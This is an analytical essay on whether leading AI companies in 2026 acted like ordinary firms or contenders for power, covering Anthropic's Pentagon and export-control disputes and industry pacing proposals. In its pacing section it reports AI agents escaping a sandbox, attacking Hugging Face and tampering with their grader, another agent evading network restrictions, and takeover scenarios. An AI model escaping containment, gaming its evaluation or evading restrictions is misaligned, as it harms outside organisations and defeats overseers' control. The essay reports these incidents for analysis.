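Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

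Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still buy it.

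### A veto or a term of sale?

Hegseth's accusation had some basis. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Requiring permission in the middle of an operation would give Anthropic more power over the military than a supplier ordinarily has over a customer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the two restrictions. Offering exceptions loosens the restrictions, but it also leaves a decision about a military operation to an unelected executive.

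In most other respects Anthropic behaved like a supplier. It had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Drug makers have refused to sell their products for executions, which doesn't give them a judge's authority. Amodei went a little further, because he decided that the law on surveillance was out of date and wrote the missing rule into a contract. That was a judgment about public policy, but the rule applied only to the Pentagon, which could switch suppliers.

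A company seeking power would have wanted its model inside as many military systems as possible. Anthropic's refusal put both revenue and influence over the armed forces at risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, as a commercial rival would. However, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If they had thought an Anthropic victory would put them under its power, they probably would not have helped it resist the government.

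The Pentagon could buy AI from someone else, so the restrictions weren't a veto. If Anthropic had gained the uncatchable lead it described to investors in 2023, and no other system could do the same work, the same two clauses would have determined what the American military could do. Terms of sale can therefore become something like public authority as a company's lead grows, even if nobody at the company wants that. Hegseth exaggerated the danger in 2026, but someone who expects decisive advantage has reason to worry about it.

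### The export controls

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer.

The government said that a trusted partner had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and give users the more dangerous abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the partner was Amazon, a major supplier to which Anthropic had promised at least $110 billion for computing by 2036. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. It called the order a misunderstanding, according to the Zambian Observer's *US Government Export Controls Force Anthropic to Block Advanced AI Models Worldwide*, and sent senior technical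 staff to Washington to argue against it.

The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again from late June and lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls the first major case of the United States using export law directly against AI models, not just chips.

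Anthropic claimed no public authority here, and it obeyed before it argued. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model when the White House asked it to. Altman's complaint was about doing business. He didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic's compliance is better evidence of its current power than of its ambitions, because a company that hoped to rule one day would also obey while it was weak. But the order interfered with the process that is supposed to produce a decisive lead. A company that plans to use its best models to build better ones loses time if the government stops some of the company's researchers from using them.

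### The warning of political retaliation

Anthropic told investors in October that its views on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to the Greek site Newsbeast, citing Politico (*Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). Anthropic also warned that, however the litigation ended, customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

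Prospectuses list many unlikely dangers, but Lin had already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. The Pentagon says it acted only to protect national security, and the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in the other case. Either way, Anthropic was claiming the right to criticise policy, which any citizen has. The warning in its prospectus reads like that of a business worried about what officials could do to it.

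### When a company did rule

Companies have held sovereign power before. The East India Company, chartered in 1600, minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and fielded an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore their oath to the Company rather than the Crown, as the columnist Gautam Mukunda recounts in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. Between 1749 and 1754 it fought its French counterpart in southern India while Britain and France were officially at peace, so the rivalry between the two companies was close to anarchy.

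Parliament took about a century to subordinate the Company:

- In 1773, after the Company had come close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal, and made the Company show ministers its correspondence on government and war.
- In 1784 Pitt's India Act set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's civil and military affairs.
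- In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading altogether. The Company went on governing India on the Crown's behalf.
- In 1858, after the Indian rebellion, the Crown took over its territory and army. Parliament dissolved what was left in 1874.

The comparison holds in some respects. The Company began as a trader and acquired the powers of a ruler, most importantly the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it gained in 1765. Parliament should have restrained it, but in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its stock or took its pay. Mukunda compares this with the more than $29 million that AI billionaires spent on a single congressional primary in New York. Parliament got the chance to restrain the Company when the Company needed money and, later, renewals of its charter. It then let the Company keep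 its army for another 85 years, because a company that ruled India under supervision was useful to Britain.

But the Company ruled people who were months away by sea and had no vote in Britain. To become sovereign, an American AI company would have to rule the country whose government can overrule it, which the Company never did. The Company's charter also gave it some of a state's powers, while no government has given an AI company the right to raise troops or collect taxes. American police can reach much of what an AI company depends on, including its staff.

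Mukunda emphasizes the G7 summit in June, where world leaders treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind like peers, though he accepts that the executives came by invitation. That same month, the Commerce Department made one of the three companies withdraw its best products.

Britain eventually brought the Company under control, but slowly. The Company raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people, and went on governing for nearly ninety more years. If an AI company gained a decisive advantage within months, a government that responded as slowly as Parliament did would be far too late.

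### Who should hold the power, according to Amodei

Amodei does not think the American government alone should have the final say over very advanced AI. In his September interview with CBS, he favoured joint oversight by several elected governments, but not "handing over" the company. He expected the joint oversight to take years to arrange.

Amodei thus wants authority to rest with a body that does not exist. Until someone creates it, Anthropic will keep making the decisions, within the limits of American law. Obsolete points out that he has also written that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both dates, the most important decisions will come before joint oversight. He gave a similar answer about Claude's constitution in February, saying that representative governments might have a say in it but that he would not arrange this yet because legislation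 is so slow.

Amodei's preference for supervision by several governments, when the law requires only one, would be odd if he wanted sovereignty. But a company might also prefer several governments because they would have to agree before they could give it an order. When Amodei said he would give the technology to "the right combination" of governments, he also assumed that he would choose the recipients. The interviewer had framed the question that way, but a government with the power to seize the company would not have to wait for an offer.

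### If governments believe it too

A government that expected the first AGI to bring decisive advantage would have little reason to leave it in private hands. The government could use contracts to make a company serve its aims, compel the company to work for it under laws like the Defense Production Act, or take the company over.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains how the government might take over a company by using its constitutional power to seize private property for "just compensation". In his example, the government gains control of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each by seizing 51% of them for $102 million. Anthropic might be much cheaper in proportion to its value, because the government would need only two shares, the founders' Class F and the trust's Class T, and neither carries any claim to the company's money. A court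 would probably put some value on control, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic was then hoping to list. The voting rights that protect the founders from shareholders could therefore make it easier for the state to replace them.

Porcaro doesn't expect nationalization soon, because the president might need approval from Congress, shareholders would sue, and engineers could leave. He thought Anthropic's prospectus might not mention the risk, but Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in it.

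Expecting a government takeover should make companies compete less fiercely with one another. In the earlier power contest, winning was worth 100 and losing −100, so each of two companies spent 50. Suppose both companies now see a 90% chance that the government will take over the winner before it can rule anyone, paying its owners 60 and leaving the loser with 0. The expected gap between winning and losing falls from 200 to 74, so each company spends only 18.5.

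The government, however, would then be in a power contest with other governments, and no court can enforce agreements between them. The government might replace the missing private money with public money and push the companies to go faster. There would also be a more serious danger of one state attacking another's project before it succeeds, which Katzke and Futerman describe. Brockman anticipated some of this in 2017, when he put a "government project" at the end of his plan for OpenAI.

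Founders who feared a dictatorship by DeepMind or Musk might also fear one by their own government. If a government takeover were likely, they would still have less reason to race each other, since the same officials would be in charge whoever won, but they would have a new reason to hide their progress from those officials.

The US government did not consistently act in 2026 as if it expected a leading AI company to gain control of the world. In February, Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." A president who expected that outcome would have tried to take over the company rather than reject its technology. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic fits the belief better, and the export controls fit it in part. By April, senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use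 it.

### What a company would have to resist

Anthropic could do very little on its own to resist the government. It turned off its models when the Commerce Department told it to, and whatever protection it had from the Pentagon came from a federal judge, who is also part of the government.

To be sovereign in the literal sense, a company would have to keep running its models after losing its last appeal. It would need chips after the government told Nvidia to stop selling to it, and computing power and electricity after its suppliers cut it off. Its staff would have to keep working under threat of arrest. If officials seized its controlling shares, its engineers would have to ignore the new owners. It would also need a way to keep soldiers out of its data centres.

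A company might not need to win a fight with a government that depended on it too heavily to start one. If officials used one company's AI to run the army, the tax system and the power grid, they could keep all their legal powers over the company but never dare to use them. The time a government would need to replace a company's AI is a rough measure of this dependence. In February 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other systems (Fortune, 2026).

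## What did the 2026 calls to slow down show about the rivalry?

Between July and November 2026 the leading AI companies had several chances to slow down, and their choices give some evidence of what they are competing for. A company that fears being dominated by a rival can be expected to refuse to slow down alone, though it might offer to if its rivals do the same and someone can verify it. An ordinary firm can be expected to slow down whenever moving fast risks lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

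### Pauses after something went wrong

In July about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the American law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI took a week to notice, as Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 1*.

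Partly in response, more than 1,290 employees of the leading companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Amodei, Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed it, but Altman had not signed when Mowshowitz wrote about it. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, because the employees were asking governments to act and no company had to slow down by itself.

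OpenAI then slowed down on its own. For two weeks it paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

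On September 20 an OpenAI agent got round the internet restrictions on a training run. OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India. By October 1 it had also pulled the release of its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably behave as OpenAI intended (Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*).

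All these pauses fit the prediction for an ordinary firm. Each followed a failure that had hurt outsiders or could have, and no company waited for its rivals to pause first. But the pauses are weaker evidence against a power contest, because anyone who hoped to rule through AI would need AI that obeyed, and would also stop to find out why their agents had ignored instructions for a week.

Pausing training is a more revealing form of restraint than shelving a release, because a company that shelves a release loses sales but can still use the model in its own research, while one that stops training falls behind its rivals. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. That would be a painful sacrifice for anyone who believed a lead of a few months could decide everything, but it is otherwise a short pause.

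### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

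He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside inspectors the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
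- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic offered to accept inspection even if no other company did, but to join a general slowdown only if others did too. The legal site Lawfare quotes a similar offer from a market-leading AI developer, which expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". One would expect such offers in a power contest, but also in the milder assurance game, where everyone would rather hold back but nobody wants to be the only one.

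Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also endorsed a version of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Three days later, ETV Bharat reports, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His answer was the most like an ordinary firm's, because it left each company to judge when its own product was ready.

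Musk's support was narrower than his three words implied. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). This kind of slowdown would do nothing to prevent a decisive lead. Each company would keep its strongest systems for itself, as a company competing for power would do anyway.

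### What the companies released in the meantime

| | Restraint | Releases and announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **Late September** | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol, Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| **October** | Anthropic lets in its first embedded evaluators | Google releases Argon and announces Gemini 4 Carbon, Meta releases Muse Wonder |
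| **November** | Anthropic delays training its next model | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. This didn't break a promise, since he had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, but Anthropic wasn't waiting for other companies either. OpenAI replaced its shelved flagship with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as nearly as good as the existing Astra at a much lower price. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, so OpenAI lost about two months of flagship sales at most.

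Google moved fastest. It announced Carbon two weeks after releasing Argon, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192*, and by November 18 it had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September, but that schedule shows little sign of it.

The releases look like commercial competition. The companies sold most of their best systems as soon as they could, whereas a company seeking power would keep them for itself. This isn't conclusive, because a company seeking power also needs revenue, but none of them seems to have treated a rival's release as anything worse than lost business.

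### Profit-seekers also want to slow down together

A company may offer to slow down only if its rivals do, even if it doesn't fear being ruled. In the market contest described earlier, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 60. Each of the two companies spends 10 and expects to end up with 70. If both cut their spending to 5, their chances stay even and each expects 75, a gain of 5. If only one cuts its spending, its chance of winning falls to one in three and it expects about 68.3, a loss of about 1.7.

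In the power contest, where losing is worth −100 and each company spends 50, a company gains 25 if both halve their spending and loses 8.3 if it does so alone. In both contests, a company benefits from slowing down only if its rival does too. The 2026 offers of general restraint, which companies made only jointly, are therefore consistent with either contest. But the loss from slowing down alone is five times as large in the power contest, so how much a company gives up without a promise from anyone else is better evidence of which contest it is in.

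Competition law exists partly because competitors can profit from agreeing to restrict output, at their customers' expense. Holland & Knight's lawyers warned that courts could treat a pacing agreement as this kind of deal. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The companies' best defence may be their releases that autumn, which they could cite as evidence that they hadn't restricted output.

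AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the request, saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, called the request a ruse.

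Other officials thought the companies needed no exemption for real safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law didn't prohibit it, and Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. But the closest official guidance, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, covers sharing technical information about threats. According to Mondaq, it doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. The legal doubt is therefore real, though it also gives the companies a convenient reason for not having agreed on anything.

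At the end of September the companies signed a White House accord, which Mowshowitz says allowed them to meet and agree on safety standards. By the end of November they do not seem to have set a joint limit on the pace of development. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

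### Letting the inspectors in

The first of Amodei's steps happened, at least in part. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

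Negotiations over those terms had been difficult. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about leaking trade secrets. By early December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. He thinks neither company has fully kept its promise of employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to hide (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

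Any company with valuable secrets would bargain this way, so the bargaining fits the market explanation well. It also fits the power explanation, because a company that feared its rivals would guard the same secrets even more closely. But such a company would also gain more from inspection, if its rivals accepted inspection too. In the harsher version of the assurance game, a company had to be 92% sure that its rival would hold back, and it could hardly be that sure without an inspector in the rival's offices.

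Six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). A competitor relying on a joint limit would also want to know when Anthropic started a training run and how much computing power it used. Anthropic considers this information commercially sensitive, so its rivals would have to trust what METR told them.

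In November, OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the industry use the measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. A company that saw its rivals as future rulers would normally hide how fast it was improving. However, figures for past models reveal less than figures for a model still in training would.

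### Six weeks given up without an accident

Anthropic then took several steps alone, which neither of the simple predictions covers. Amodei described them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

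Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. It barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models during the new model's first 14 days, except for safety work. The Greek site InfoCom reported that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security tasks and that more than 100 others were due to join them.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, a rival level with Anthropic at the start would be about 1.27 times as capable as Anthropic after the six weeks. In the earlier example of a sudden take-off, a rival one month from the blow-up date would be about 2.4 times as capable as a company six weeks behind it. A company that expected a take-off soon and feared being ruled by the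 winner would be taking a serious risk by falling six weeks behind.

Anthropic's delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks. The company didn't expect to receive the last of the computing capacity it was renting from SpaceX until December, so it might have had to wait for some of its chips anyway. The delay may also have helped it maintain its reputation for caution. But it can't have been meant to promote Anthropic's share sale, because the company announced the delay eleven days after trading began.

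Amodei proposed that Congress make all companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic's own wait was 14 days, less than a quarter of that. This suggests that Anthropic was concerned about its rivals, since it would otherwise have waited the full period by itself. But it probably did not fear subjection above everything, because then it would hardly have waited at all.

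### To freeze a lead or to catch up

Critics suggested a simpler explanation, self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when he proposed that everyone slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, said the November proposals would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. China's *Global Times* made the same charge against the United States as a whole.

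Amodei's record gives the critics some support. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and he came to favour slowing down once Anthropic was ahead. He explains that the 2023 models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. His argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company's position at both dates. Musk's motives are open to question for the opposite reason, because xAI was behind in both 2023 and 2026 and stood to catch up if the leaders slowed down.

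Still, a wish to freeze a lead can't explain a delay that applies only to the leader. Anthropic's six-week delay gave its competitors time to catch up, and during that time Google released a model that Google says ranks first on a coding index. The proposed legislation fits the critics' explanation better, because a limit on every company would keep them in the same order. But if a waiting period covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, other companies could keep catching up while the leader waited.

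The freezing theory also fits a leader who wants profit better than one who wants to rule. Amodei is asking for a legal limit on the speed of the self-improvement that might turn a small lead into domination, and for government power to block training when safeguards fall behind. A leader confident of winning absolute power should oppose both. A leader who wants to rule might still support them if he thought someone else would win or expected Congress to do nothing.

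The fear Amodei expresses is mostly of states. He rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also says that a pause would delay great benefits and that safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes Amodei would not. As with the earlier offer to call off the race, accepting such a pause would be a sign of fear, but refusing it could just as easily come from a sincere belief in AI's benefits as from ambition or a wish for profit.

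Several things could help separate these motives. METR's staff could check whether Anthropic stops using a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days, and whether OpenAI keeps using models it has withheld from the public. The companies could drop their request for an antitrust exemption and accept limits set by the government alone, which would still protect the public but give them less chance to run a cartel. If xAI took the lead and Musk still supported the same limits, that would show he wasn't merely trying to catch up.

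January will be an early test of Anthropic's motives. If the company is satisfied with its safety work by then, it will start training and outsiders will learn little. If it isn't satisfied, and Google or OpenAI has pulled ahead, Anthropic would lose both sales and competitive position by extending the delay. Neither a plan to freeze its own lead nor a fear of being ruled by the winner would explain that choice.
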